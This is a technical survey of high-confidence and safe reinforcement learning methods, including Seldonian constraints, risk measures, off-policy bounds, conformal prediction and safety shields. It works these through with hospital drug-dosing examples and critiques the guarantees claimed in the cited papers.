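The last column is 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. Thomas leaves open whether this lower figure holds for Daedalus, whose rounds share training data and so are not independent. Even if it does, a 40% chance of at least one bad policy in ten rounds is far above the 5% that the user asked for. Rounds that end in No Solution Found also count towards k, because a bad policy could have passed in any of them.

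If the hospital knows that it will run ten rounds, it can give each an error probability of 0.005. With Hoeffding's inequality, this widens the margin by a third, or requires 77% more data for the same margin. If it doesn't know the number of rounds, it can use a shrinking series such as Tangri and Calliess's, which gives the tenth test about 0.00045. A confidence sequence covers repeated looks at one candidate, but each new candidate still needs its own share of δ. The easiest remedy is to test less often. Testing once at the end of the year instead of every month uses one share instead of twelve and provides a larger sample for the test.

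*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) presents a method for single decisions, such as how to rank search results, that retests the new policy after every decision. It deploys the new policy when the lower bound on that policy's performance reaches the upper bound on the current policy's. According to their theorem, the method avoids deploying a worse policy at any given time with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 0.90 in their experiments. Some of those experiments run for a million rounds, over which the union bound on the chance of ever deploying a worse policy exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. The method also trains and tests on the same records, so even the single-round guarantee is doubtful. Jagerman and colleagues nevertheless saw no bad deployment in any repetition, probably because the empirical Bernstein bounds they used are so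 conservative.

### How many of the returned policies are bad

Most of the returned policies can be bad even when δ is small, as in the earlier example of a thousand hospitals. The share that are bad depends on how often the search finds a good candidate and how often a good candidate passes the test.

Suppose the thousand hospitals each run the algorithm once with δ = 0.05. In 900 of them, the best candidate the search can find is worse than the doctors' policy, and 45 of these candidates (5%) pass the test. In the other 100, the candidate is better, and 30 pass.

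| Candidate | Searches | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the baseline | 900 | 45 |
| Better than the baseline | 100 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 75 |

The guarantee holds because only 45 of the 1,000 runs (4.5%) return a bad policy. But of the 75 hospitals that receive a new policy, 45 (60%) are worse off. Similarly, when a disease is rare, most positive screening results can be false even if the test rarely errs on healthy people.

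A 30% pass rate for good candidates isn't unusually low. For example, the new heparin policy has a true average of 0.752. If its weighted returns again have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average over 400 test stays has to reach about 0.766 for Student's t to give a lower bound of 0.70. If such averages are roughly normally distributed, that happens about 36% of the time.

The 5% pass rate for bad candidates, however, is a worst case that applies to candidates just below ρ₋ when the bound is tight. Much worse candidates rarely pass, so the bad policies that pass tend to be only slightly bad. Concentration inequalities are also conservative. If only 0.5% of the bad candidates passed, and 30 good ones still did, about 13% of the returned policies would be bad.

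A better search for candidate policies also reduces the share of bad policies among those that pass the test. If half of 1,000 candidates were good, and 30% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones passed, the hospitals would receive 150 good policies and 25 bad ones, so 14% would be bad. A hospital can't determine either pass rate from its own data, but it can estimate both by running the whole procedure many times on a simulator.

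### Constraints that the user defines

The test so far compares average returns. The Seldonian framework of Thomas and colleagues applies the same procedure to any harm that the user can measure. It states the designer's task as

maximise f(a) subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i.

Here f measures how useful the learning algorithm a is, and each gᵢ covers one kind of unwanted behaviour, as g did earlier. The designer searches over algorithms instead of policies because the probability concerns the random data, not any fixed policy.

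The framework divides the work between two people. The designer builds an algorithm that keeps the constraints for a broad class of definitions of g. The user then supplies a definition and a δ, without having to know the value of g for any policy. In their reinforcement learning algorithm, which they tried on simulated insulin dosing, the user only has to score recorded trajectories. With r′ as the score, the constraint is

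g(π) = E[r′ | π₀] − E[r′ | π].

To limit bleeds as described earlier, the heparin hospital could set r′ to −1 for a stay with a serious bleed and 0 for any other. If 4% of patients have a serious bleed under the doctors' policy and 6% under the new one, g is −0.04 + 0.06 = 0.02, which violates the constraint. Older algorithms that guarantee only the average return are the special case where the unwanted behaviour is a drop in that return.

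Each constraint has its own δ, so a hospital that wants all the constraints to hold at the same time with probability 0.95 has to divide 0.05 among the δs.

Thomas and colleagues also tested the idea by predicting grades for 43,303 Brazilian university students. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's on average. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the difference between men's and women's average errors within 0.05, with about 95% confidence. In a second task, they tested five definitions of fairness one at a time. Their algorithms reliably satisfied each definition, while two existing fairness methods each violated at least one. The algorithms do not protect against harm that the user has not defined.

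### Several objectives at once

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* builds a guarantee of this kind into the search itself. Satija and colleagues give each objective its own reward and require the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline on all of them. The user also gives each objective a weight. In the model estimated from the data, the algorithm maximises the weighted sum of the returns under two restrictions. One is the budget for change from the softer version of SPIBB, which allows only small shifts towards poorly recorded actions. The other applies to every state s and objective k:

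Σₐ π(a | s) Aₖ(s, a) ≥ 0,

where Aₖ(s, a) is the estimated gain on objective k from taking action a once, compared with following the baseline throughout. Without this second restriction, a large gain on one objective could hide a loss on another.

They compared multi-objective SPIBB with a method that searches for a policy and then runs one importance-sampling test per objective, each with error probability δ/d for d objectives. The first comparison used 100 random grids in which the program had to reach a goal while avoiding pits, with 10 to 2,000 recorded trajectories and δ = 0.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the weighted sum often did worse than the baseline on at least one objective, regardless of the amount of data. Adding the restriction on Aₖ without the budget reduced these failures, but they were still common on small data sets. Multi-objective SPIBB and the importance-sampling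 method both kept their failure rates below 10%. With tuned settings, multi-objective SPIBB improved more than the importance-sampling method on the same data. With more than 17 objectives, both mostly returned the baseline policy.

The importance-sampling version breaks the one-test rule. It mixes its new policy with the baseline in ten proportions, tests all ten mixtures on the same held-out data and returns the best one that passes. With δ = 0.1, the union bound on the probability of an error across ten tests is 1, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. The mixtures are similar and tend to pass or fail together, which may be why the observed failure rate stayed low.

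The second comparison used intensive-care records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Satija and colleagues sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) into 25 actions. Survival earned a reward of 100 and death −100. A second reward subtracted 10 for each treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times in that state. The table shows estimated results on held-out patients when the user gave weight only to survival:

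| Policy | Survival return | Penalty for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| With the restriction on Aₖ only | 91.6 | 15.2 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Importance-sampling tests | 66.0 | 13.4 |

The figure of 97.7 is hard to believe. The recorded stays averaged about 57 hours, or 14 steps of four hours. Even if every patient survived, the reward of 100 at the end of such a stay, discounted at γ = 0.99, would give a return of about 88 unless stays became much shorter. The estimate probably reflects errors in evaluating a policy that is very different from what doctors do. The actions the policy recommended had been recorded an average of only 5.3 times in the state concerned, compared with 138 times for the doctors' most common choices.

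The safe methods avoided such recommendations, but the statistical support for them is weak. For multi-objective SPIBB on these data, Satija and colleagues fixed δ at 1, which guarantees nothing, and tuned only the budget ε. Under their theorem, the loss can be as large as εVₘₐₓ/(1 − γ), where Vₘₐₓ is 100 for survival. With the chosen ε of 0.01, that is 100 points, while the estimated gain over the doctors was 1.3. The method based on importance-sampling tests probably returned the doctors' policy, because its result was the same for every δ from 0.1 to 0.9 and the unrounded figure, 65.95, equals an estimate of the doctors' performance elsewhere in the paper.

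With equal weight on survival and common treatments, multi-objective SPIBB reached an estimated survival return of 86.8 and a penalty of only 2.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same weights did just as well (87.2 and 2.4), so the improvement came from the second reward, not the safety method. Doctors usually gave no vasopressors in 722 of the 750 states. Reinforcement learning that considered only survival recommended them in 562 of those states, while the SPIBB policy with equal weights recommended them in 93. Satija and colleagues warn that none of these policies is ready for use on patients.

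### The objection that the test refuses too often

A common complaint about these methods is that they rarely return a new policy. The heparin policy is better than the doctors' policy, but it would pass the hospital's test only 36% of the time. To raise the pass rate to 80%, the hospital would need about 1,460 test stays and more than 1,800 stays in total.

Jagerman and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this complaint, because they also ran their method without confidence bounds. That version deploys a new policy as soon as its estimated average is higher. It never fell below the baseline in their experiments, and it often improved sooner than the version with bounds. On a text-classification task with 53 categories, its gain over the baseline after a million rounds was 14% larger. When simulated users clicked on search results almost at random, the version with bounds never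 deployed a new ranking. Under the same conditions, a method that explored freely learned to do better than the baseline on two of the three data sets.

On the third data set, though, that free exploration gave users worse results than the baseline early on, and refusing to deploy was the right decision. These experiments also had plenty of data. When data were scarce, as in the smallest grid experiments of Satija and colleagues, methods without a confidence requirement often made results worse.

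Thomas and colleagues reply that No Solution Found is acceptable when a working policy is already in place, and that quasi-Seldonian algorithms need far less data. The user can also choose a larger δ. These answers are good for a hospital whose current dosing is adequate, but weaker where current treatment is poor, because each refusal keeps patients on the worse treatment and δ doesn't account for that harm. Thomas and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework may not suit applications that have no default to fall back on.

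### The objection that the future may differ from the past

More data reduce refusals, but they don't help if the environment changes. The guarantee is then only approximate, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge. Advertisers often handle this by retraining every day on recent data. A hospital could likewise discard old records. But if it kept only the latest 100 of its 500 stays, its Hoeffding margin would more than double.

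The *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, Seldonian ML's software for building such algorithms, lists later research on this problem. Some of it covers environments that keep changing, and some covers models trained on people in one city and used in another with different demographics. For changing environments, Chandak and colleagues estimate how a new policy would have performed in each past period and extrapolate the trend.

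For example, suppose a new dosing rule would have had an average return of 0.80 three years ago, 0.76 two years ago and 0.72 last year. The overall average is 0.76, so with enough records the rule would pass the ordinary test against a baseline of 0.70. But extending a straight line through the three values gives 0.68 for the coming year. If the doctors' policy stays at 0.70, the hospital should keep the doctors' policy.

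If the three yearly estimates are equally precise, the forecast has seven times the variance of their average, so the hospital needs about seven times as many records for the same margin. The forecast also assumes that the trend will continue, instead of assuming that nothing changes. That may be reasonable for bacteria that slowly become resistant to a drug. It fails if the laboratory switches to a new clotting test next month, because no trend in the old records would predict the switch.

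## Bounding bad outcomes instead of the average

Suppose a hospital's current treatment gives every patient a return of 0.70. A new treatment gives 98% of patients a return of 0.75, but the other 2% have a severe reaction and a return of 0. The new treatment's mean return is 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735, so it is better on average. If 1,000 patients try it and 20 have the reaction, the empirical Bernstein inequality gives a 95% lower bound of 0.717 on the mean. This is above 0.70, so the new treatment passes the test.

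The test is right about the mean. To catch the reactions, the hospital has to bound some other property of the returns.

### Measures that register rare harm

The simplest measure is the *probability of a harmful event*, such as a return below 0.5. This probability is 0 under the current treatment and 2% under the new one.

The *variance* also rises, from 0 to 0.011, but unusually good outcomes can raise it as well as bad ones. A treatment that gave 98% of patients 0.70 and 2% a perfect 1 would have a higher variance than the current treatment, although no patient would be worse off.

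The α-*quantile*, which finance calls value at risk, is the lowest return x such that at least a share α of patients score x or less. The new treatment's 1% quantile is 0, which reveals the reactions, but its 5% quantile is 0.75, which is better than the current treatment's 0.70. A hospital that checked only the 5% quantile would miss the reactions.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return of the worst-off share α. The worst-off 5% under the new treatment are the 2% who score 0 and another 3% who score 0.75, so their average is 0.45, compared with 0.70 under the current treatment. The new treatment has the lower CVaR for every share below 30%, so the choice of α matters less here than for the quantile.

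Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, gives a formula for CVaR that also works when many patients have exactly the same return:

CVaR_α = max over b of ( b − E[max(b − G, 0)] / α ),

where G is a patient's return. With α = 0.05, the best b is 0.75, and the result is 0.75 − (0.02 × 0.75)/0.05 = 0.45. A common shortcut averages all returns at or below the α-quantile, but it is reliable only for continuous distributions. Here the 5% quantile is 0.75, so the shortcut averages everyone and gives 0.735.

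Farhi's own method searches for the policy with the highest probability of reaching a chosen return. It adds the return still needed to the state, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can solve the problem. His example is a traveller who wants the best chance of arriving on time, not the shortest average journey. The result can depend heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, the current treatment has a 100% chance of reaching it and the new one has a 98% chance. With a threshold of 0.72, the new treatment's chance is still 98%, but the current one's falls to 0%. The method also treats a return just below the threshold the same as a return of 0, so once a patient can no longer reach the threshold, all actions score the same. The algorithm only estimates these probabilities, so the hospital would still need to test the resulting policy on held-out records.

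### One band for every measure

The DKW inequality, introduced earlier with Anderson's bound, bounds all these measures at once. With 1,000 directly observed outcomes and δ = 0.05, the true share of patients at or below each return is within 4.3 percentage points of the observed share, for every return at the same time. These limits form a band around the observed distribution. The hospital bounds a measure by finding its lowest and highest values among all distributions inside the band. The highest variance, for example, comes from moving 4.3% of the patients to a return of 0 and another 4.3% to a return of 1.

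If exactly 20 of the 1,000 patients react, the band gives these intervals:

| Measure | Current treatment | New treatment | 95% interval for the new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.735 | 0.703 to 0.761 |
| Probability of a return of 0 | 0% | 2% | 0% to 6.3% |
| Variance | 0 | 0.011 | 0 to 0.037 |
| 5% quantile | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 |
| CVaR, worst-off 5% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0 to 0.75 |

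All five intervals are correct simultaneously with probability at least 0.95, because they all come from the same band. The hospital can therefore choose which measure to report after looking at the data.

The band still certifies that the new treatment has a higher mean, but it gives almost no information about the worst-off 5% of patients. If 2% of patients keep reacting, the lower limit on the average for the worst-off 5% stays at 0 until the hospital has about 2,050 outcomes. The hospital needs about 6,600 outcomes to show that this group averages below 0.70, and about 74,000 to narrow the margin to half a percentage point.

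When the hospital cares about one fixed threshold, a binomial bound is much tighter than the DKW bound. With 20 reactions among 1,000 patients, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for the reaction rate is 1.2% to 3.1%. Fewer than 4,000 patients are enough for a margin of half a percentage point. The DKW margin is the same at every threshold, so it has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where the observed share varies most from sample to sample, and far more than it does near 2%.

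The hospital must choose the threshold before it sees the outcomes. If it wants to check ten thresholds, it can split δ among them, which raises the upper limit on the reaction rate to only about 3.6%. The wider band is useful mainly when the hospital can't say in advance what kind of bad outcome it is looking for.

### Reweighting the whole distribution

Suppose instead that the hospital has 1,000 old records. The doctors gave each patient the new treatment with probability 1/2. Of the 500 patients who received it, 10 reacted. To judge a policy that always gives the new treatment, the hospital assigns these 500 patients' records a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0.

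The weighted returns are 1.5 for 490 stays and 0 for the other 510. Their average, 0.735, is correct for the new policy, but their distribution is very different from the new policy's, with a variance of 0.56 instead of 0.011. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) shows that weighting the returns corrects only the mean.

They estimate the variance from the identity

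σ² = E[wG²] − (E[wG])²,

where w is the importance weight. Squaring a single sample average to get the last term would introduce squared weights and bias the result. They therefore split the trajectories into two halves, compute the average of wG in each half, and multiply the two averages. The estimate is unbiased, though it can come out negative.

An upper limit on the variance requires an upper bound on E[wG²], but truncating large weighted values gives only lower bounds. The researchers therefore subtract the largest possible value of G² before weighting. This makes every sample negative or zero, so the long tail is on the lower side and truncating it can only raise the average. An upper bound on the truncated average is then also an upper bound on the untruncated one. Since the weights average 1, adding the subtracted value back gives an upper bound on E[wG²].

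Tests of the method used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a recommendation system and a small grid, with 100 trials each. The intervals with guaranteed coverage were often wide. Bootstrap intervals were narrower but can miss the true variance with probability greater than δ.

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, reweight the distribution itself. They estimate the share of patients with a return of x or less under the new policy as

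F̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · 1{Gᵢ ≤ x},

where the last factor is 1 if stay i has a return of x or less and 0 otherwise. The weight now multiplies a count instead of a return. In the example, the 10 reactions each count double, so the estimated share at 0 is 20/1,000, or 2%. The estimate is unbiased at every x.

The DKW inequality doesn't apply to this estimate, because it requires each record to count equally and the total to be 1. Chandak and colleagues build a band in another way:

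1. Choose a few returns as *key points*, using 5% of the data. They used about seven key points for 1,000 trajectories.
2. At each key point, compute a confidence interval for the mean of w · 1{G ≤ x}, for instance with the truncated bound from the 2015 evaluation paper. The error probabilities of these intervals must add up to at most δ.
3. Fill in the band between key points. The share at or below x can't fall as x rises, so each lower limit also holds to the right of its key point and each upper limit to the left.

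The resulting band bounds the mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR simultaneously, as the DKW band does for direct observations, but it is usually wider. With the 1,000 old records, the empirical Bernstein inequality gives a 95% upper limit of 5.4% on the reaction rate if the hospital uses all of δ for this one limit. If it splits δ equally between upper and lower limits at seven key points, the upper limit is about 7%, compared with 6.3% for 1,000 direct observations. This example has only one decision and no weight above 2, but the weights grow exponentially with the number of decisions, as they do when bounding the mean.

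In simulations with δ = 0.05, the universal bounds on the mean were competitive with the 2015 bound designed for the mean alone. For the variance, the universal bounds often needed a tenth as much data as the specialised variance method, which squares an estimate of the mean and so makes the effect of large weights much worse. The variance and CVaR depend on the tails of the distribution, so bounding them took more data than bounding the median.

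These tests used fairly similar policies. In the recommendation task, the behaviour policy followed the evaluation policy half the time and acted at random otherwise, so the ratio at a single step could not exceed 2. A new medical policy may differ much more from what doctors do.

Both methods also need the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions. An automated insulin pump can record these, and the universal method then remains valid even if the pump's choices depended on information that the new policy won't have. When doctors make the decisions, the hospital would have to estimate the probabilities, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage guarantee then no longer holds. If the doctors also relied on something missing from the records, such as how ill a patient looked, even unlimited data may not give the right distribution.

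The universal method can allow for a change of setting. If the distribution of returns at a second hospital differs from the first by at most 1 percentage point at every return, widening the band by 1 point keeps it valid. But the size of the difference can't be determined from the old records, so someone has to supply it. Even a 1-point allowance is large for a reaction that affects 2% of patients.

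### Bands that allow repeated checks

The bands described so far are valid for a sample size that the hospital fixes in advance. But a hospital that introduces a treatment gradually would want to check after every patient and stop if too many react badly.

*Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) constructs a confidence band that holds for every return and after every patient, even if earlier outcomes influence later ones. Since the distribution may change from patient to patient, the band covers the average of the distributions so far and gives no guarantee about future patients.

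Each new value divides the range of returns into smaller intervals, and the margin at a given return depends on how many times the interval around it has been split. After t patients and m splits, the margin is at most

λ/8 + (m ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (λt) + m/t,

where the user chooses λ in advance. In the treatment example, only two values ever occur, so m is at most 2. With λ = 0.2, the margin after 1,000 patients is about 5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for DKW, which is a small price for unlimited checks. If the returns vary continuously and patients are independent, a typical return has been through about 13 splits by then, and the margin is nearer 9 points even with a better λ. Combining several values of λ lets the margin keep shrinking as data accumulate.

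Data with a trend are harder to bound. If each patient does better than all the previous ones, every outcome splits the top interval again, and the band there can become too wide to be useful.

Hultberg and colleagues also give a version for importance-weighted data. It requires only that each weight has an expected value of 1 given the past, so the weights need no upper limit. They illustrated it with a single run on synthetic data, so its typical width in practice is unclear.

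### Predicting one patient's outcome

A doctor may want a range for the next patient's return instead of a bound on a property of the whole population. *Conformal prediction* provides one as follows:

1. Train a model on some of the records to predict returns.
2. For each of n other patients, measure the distance between the actual and predicted return.
3. Sort these errors and let q be number (n + 1)(1 − α) in the list, rounded up.
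4. For the next patient, report the range from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

If the next patient comes from the same population and receives the same policy, the model's error for that patient is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, though a poor model produces a wider range.

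This guarantee doesn't protect against rare harm. Suppose the model predicts 0.75 for everyone on the new treatment, and 20 of 1,000 calibration patients have a severe reaction. With α = 0.05, q is the 951st smallest error, which is 0, so the reported range is the single value 0.75. This is a valid 95% prediction because it is correct for 98% of patients, but it excludes every severe reaction. With α = 0.01, q is 0.75, and the range covers every possible return from 0 to 1.

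A prediction range also can't replace a confidence interval for the mean. In the first case, the prediction range excludes the true mean of 0.735. A confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards a point with more data, but a prediction range has to stay wide enough to cover the differences between patients.

The coverage of 1 − α is an average over patients. If 10% of patients have had a recent operation, 95% ranges could be right for only half of them and for all the other patients. This coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration patients and α = 0.05, one hospital's true coverage typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

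The assumption behind the ranking fails when the old records come from a different policy. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) extends the approach to a new policy and to sequences of decisions, and notes that most earlier work on evaluating policies considered only average effects. One remedy is to weight each calibration patient by the importance weight of their whole trajectory, but these weights again become very uneven over long stays.

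In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) take a short stretch of recorded rewards and complete it with a random draw from a learned distribution of later returns. They then sample these partly artificial returns, favouring states and actions the new policy would encounter more often. This avoids weighting whole trajectories. In tests that included mountain car, coverage was better than with ranges taken directly from the learned distribution.

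The formal guarantee is weaker than for ordinary conformal prediction because it is asymptotic, and errors in the learned distribution or the estimated weights reduce the coverage. Using longer recorded stretches makes the predicted range depend less on the model. If bleeds tend to occur late in a stay and the model underestimates how often they occur, short stretches will make the range too optimistic.

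*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses conformal methods to decide which patients to treat. A new patient receives the treatment only if a conformal p-value is at most α and the model predicts a better outcome with treatment than without. The safety guarantee holds for finite samples even if the outcome model is wrong, though a poor model can reduce the benefit to patients. If every patient in the data had an even chance of treatment and the model's predictions converge to the truth, the method also achieves the best possible average benefit as the sample grows.

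## Checking and overriding actions while the system runs

The bounds described so far help a hospital decide whether to adopt a policy or treat a patient. A hospital can also check each action when a policy proposes it, using a *shield*, a component that replaces any action whose estimated risk is too high. A shield works with any policy, even one that is still learning.

For heparin, let the unsafe state be a clotting time so long that a serious bleed is likely, and let the fallback be a cautious dosing protocol that the hospital already trusts. At each decision, the shield works as follows:

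1. For every available action, estimate the probability that the patient reaches the unsafe state if this action comes next and the fallback takes over afterwards.
2. Block every action whose probability is above a threshold, here 1%.
3. If the policy's proposed action is not blocked, carry it out.
4. Otherwise, take the fallback's action instead.

The original version of this idea uses a threshold of zero and an exact model of the system. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) call it the classical shield in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. The shield blocks every action that could ever lead to the unsafe state, so checking one action at a time protects the whole run. It never interferes with a policy that was already perfectly safe. But nearly every dose carries some risk, so a classical shield in a hospital might block most actions.

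### Using an upper limit on risk

With a threshold above zero, the result depends on how well the hospital knows the probabilities. Suppose these are its records for one patient state, where the fallback followed each action:

| Action | Times recorded | Unsafe results | Estimated risk | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7.2% |
| Hold | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| Lower | 300 | 0 | 0% | 0.99% |

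A shield that uses the estimates allows all three actions, and "raise" looks as safe as any because doctors have rarely tried it. A shield that uses the upper limits from the exact binomial bound blocks "raise" and allows the other two.

### How small risks add up

The 300 trials of "lower" without a failure show only that its risk is at most about 1%, though the true risk may be much smaller. If each of 100 decisions in a long stay carries an independent 1% risk, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

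To keep the total risk near 1%, the union bound allows about 0.01% per decision. Certifying a risk that low for one action in one state takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the limits must hold simultaneously for all 18,750 pairs of state and action in the treatment problem described earlier, each pair needs about 128,000 failure-free trials, for a total of 2.4 billion recorded decisions.

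Even a shield that knows the exact probabilities can let the total risk exceed its threshold, as a small example from Heck and colleagues shows. A run has three stages. In each of the first two, the system can take either a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster, and the third stage has an unavoidable 10% risk. Suppose the threshold is 20%. Taking the risky action in the first stage and the safe one in the second gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9², or 19%, so the shield allows the risky action. In the second stage, taking the risky action gives a 19% risk from that point on, so the shield allows it again. A policy that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 27.1%.

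### What a shield can guarantee over a whole run

To keep the total below 20% in this example, the shield has to block the second risky action only if the policy took the first. But Heck and colleagues prove with another small example that even a shield with a complete memory of the run can't be both safe and fully permissive. A coin flip sends the system to state A or state B. Each state has a harmless action and one that always causes disaster, and the limit on total risk is 50%.

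A policy that causes disaster in only one of A and B is within the limit, but a policy that causes disaster in both exceeds it. When a run reaches A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in B. If it allows the disastrous action in A, it must block the disastrous action in B, which interferes with the acceptable policy that causes disaster only in B. A similar example exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

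A shield therefore needs a rule for the branches that the current run did not take. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield calculates the risk of those branches as if the policy took the safest actions there. It never interferes with a safe policy, but the total risk can exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield uses the most dangerous actions instead. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their tests it was about as restrictive as the classical shield.

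Their best results came from starting with the classical shield and adding permitted choices one at a time, taken from old logs or from earlier runs. After each addition, the method computes the highest risk that any policy could reach under the new shield, and it cancels the addition if this exceeds the limit. They tested it on a slippery corridor, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management problem. The table shows results for an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety:

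| Shield | Power management (limit 1%): risk | Choices allowed | Smaller drone grid (limit 20%): risk | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 77% | 0% | 21% |
| Local threshold | 47.9% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built from earlier runs | 1.0% | 79% | 16.0% | 54% |
| Built from logs | 1.0% | 79% | 20.0% | 66% |

In both tasks, the local threshold blocked no actions. In many other cases it behaved like the classical shield, so it was either useless or very strict.

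The method updates the shield only between runs, because updating it during a run could make every run end in disaster even if each updated shield were safe on its own. In the coin-flip example, if a run reached A, the shield would be updated to allow the disastrous action there. A run that reached B would start from the same original shield, and the update would allow the disastrous action at B instead.

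### Shields built from samples

All of these shields require exact transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace them with intervals. They sample every action in every state, compute a binomial confidence interval for each transition probability, and divide δ among the transitions. The shield then uses the worst-case probabilities within these intervals.

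The shield also keeps a *violation budget*, which starts at p, the highest acceptable probability of a violation in one run. When the policy proposes an action, it must also assign a budget to each possible next state. Suppose the current budget is 1%, and raising the heparin rate leads to the target range with probability 0.8 and to an overshoot with probability 0.2. The policy could assign 0.25% to the target range and 4% to the overshoot, because 0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 4% = 1%. If the confidence interval for the overshoot probability extends up to 0.25, the worst-case average is 1.19%, which exceeds the budget, so the shield rejects this division. The policy could then lower the overshoot's budget to 3.25%, but only if the fallback can keep the risk of a violation after an overshoot that low.

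If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that stays within the shield's limits has a violation probability of at most p. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield can allow every policy that is safe under the worst case. This doesn't contradict the coin-flip result, because their policy specifies its plans for both branches in advance. It can assign a budget of 100% to A and 0% to B, and the shield enforces those budgets.

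The probabilities p and δ refer to different failures. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, there is up to a 5% chance that at least one interval is wrong. If so, the extra risk can affect every later run under that shield.

No number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. The method therefore assumes either that the user knows which transitions can occur, or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. A drug reaction rarer than that minimum would violate the second assumption.

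The tests used a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a version of Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 simulated samples per state–action pair. Shields based on point estimates often missed the required safety level when there were few samples. The robust shields met it, but they earned less reward on small samples and sometimes could not be built on the smallest ones. The main evidence that the robust shields are safe is the proof, because each evaluation had only 15 episodes. Even if none of the 15 had a violation, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of up to 18%.

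*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler budget. It trains one policy for the task and a backup policy that only avoids violations. At step t, the system takes the task policy's action only if the risk of a violation, with the backup in control from then on, is below a limit εₜ. The limits sum to at most ε over the whole run. With ε = 1% and equal limits over 100 steps, each limit is 0.01%, the same per-decision risk as in the earlier calculation.

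According to their theorem, the risk of the whole run then stays within ε if the backup's own risk at the start is below ε. The conditions as stated seem to allow almost twice that risk. Suppose a patient arrives with an unavoidable 0.9% risk at the first decision. The shield rejects the task policy's action, the backup incurs the 0.9%, and each of the next 99 decisions can still add 0.01%, for a total of nearly 1.9%. Counting the backup's initial risk towards ε would fix this.

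When the probabilities come from data, the theorem requires a number of visits to every state–action pair on the order of

(H/ε′)² |S| ln(|A||S|/δ),

where H is the number of steps within which any danger must become apparent, and ε′ is a margin smaller than the limit per step. For 750 states, 25 actions, H = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε′ close to 0.01%, this is about 10¹⁴ visits, leaving aside a constant factor.

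In simulated grid worlds and control tasks, the method needed far less data than that and reached the required safety level in almost all cases. When given exact probabilities, it earned more reward on four tasks than a shield that divides the budget among next states, because its policy has fewer choices to learn. On the media-streaming task, however, its measured safety was 95.1%, below the required 96%. A neural-network version reduced violations in the Atari game Seaquest, but the guarantee covers that version only if the learned model is accurate enough.

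Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, pool data across states by assuming that every transition probability is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. The uncertainty about an action is then proportional to √(φᵀV⁻¹φ), where φ is its list of features and V combines the features of all recorded decisions. If every state–action pair has its own feature, this expression equals 1/√(n + 1) for a pair with n visits, and pooling does not help. With fewer, shared features, each record also reduces the uncertainty about similar situations.

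Hashimoto and colleagues compute a set of states from which, with a stated confidence, the system can stay inside a chosen region for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Their proof assumes independent data for each of the N steps and a region fixed in advance. In practice, they use the same data to search for the region and to update the shield repeatedly, which they acknowledge the theorem doesn't cover. They illustrate the method with one numerical experiment.

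### Extending a known safe region

When doses and measurements vary continuously, some assumption must connect tried actions with untried ones. A *Gaussian process* predicts the result of an untried action from the results of similar ones, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the data. A function called the kernel defines what counts as similar.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, use such a model to explore safely. They start with policies already known to be safe, for instance from a simulator. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

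1. Fit the model, and keep every description of the system that lies within β standard deviations of its predictions.
2. For each policy in the safe set, compute the highest expected cost under any of these descriptions.
3. Add a new policy if this cost, plus an allowance D for how far the new policy departs from the safe one, is at most the limit d.
4. Run the safe policy that leads to the most uncertain situations, and add the results to the data.

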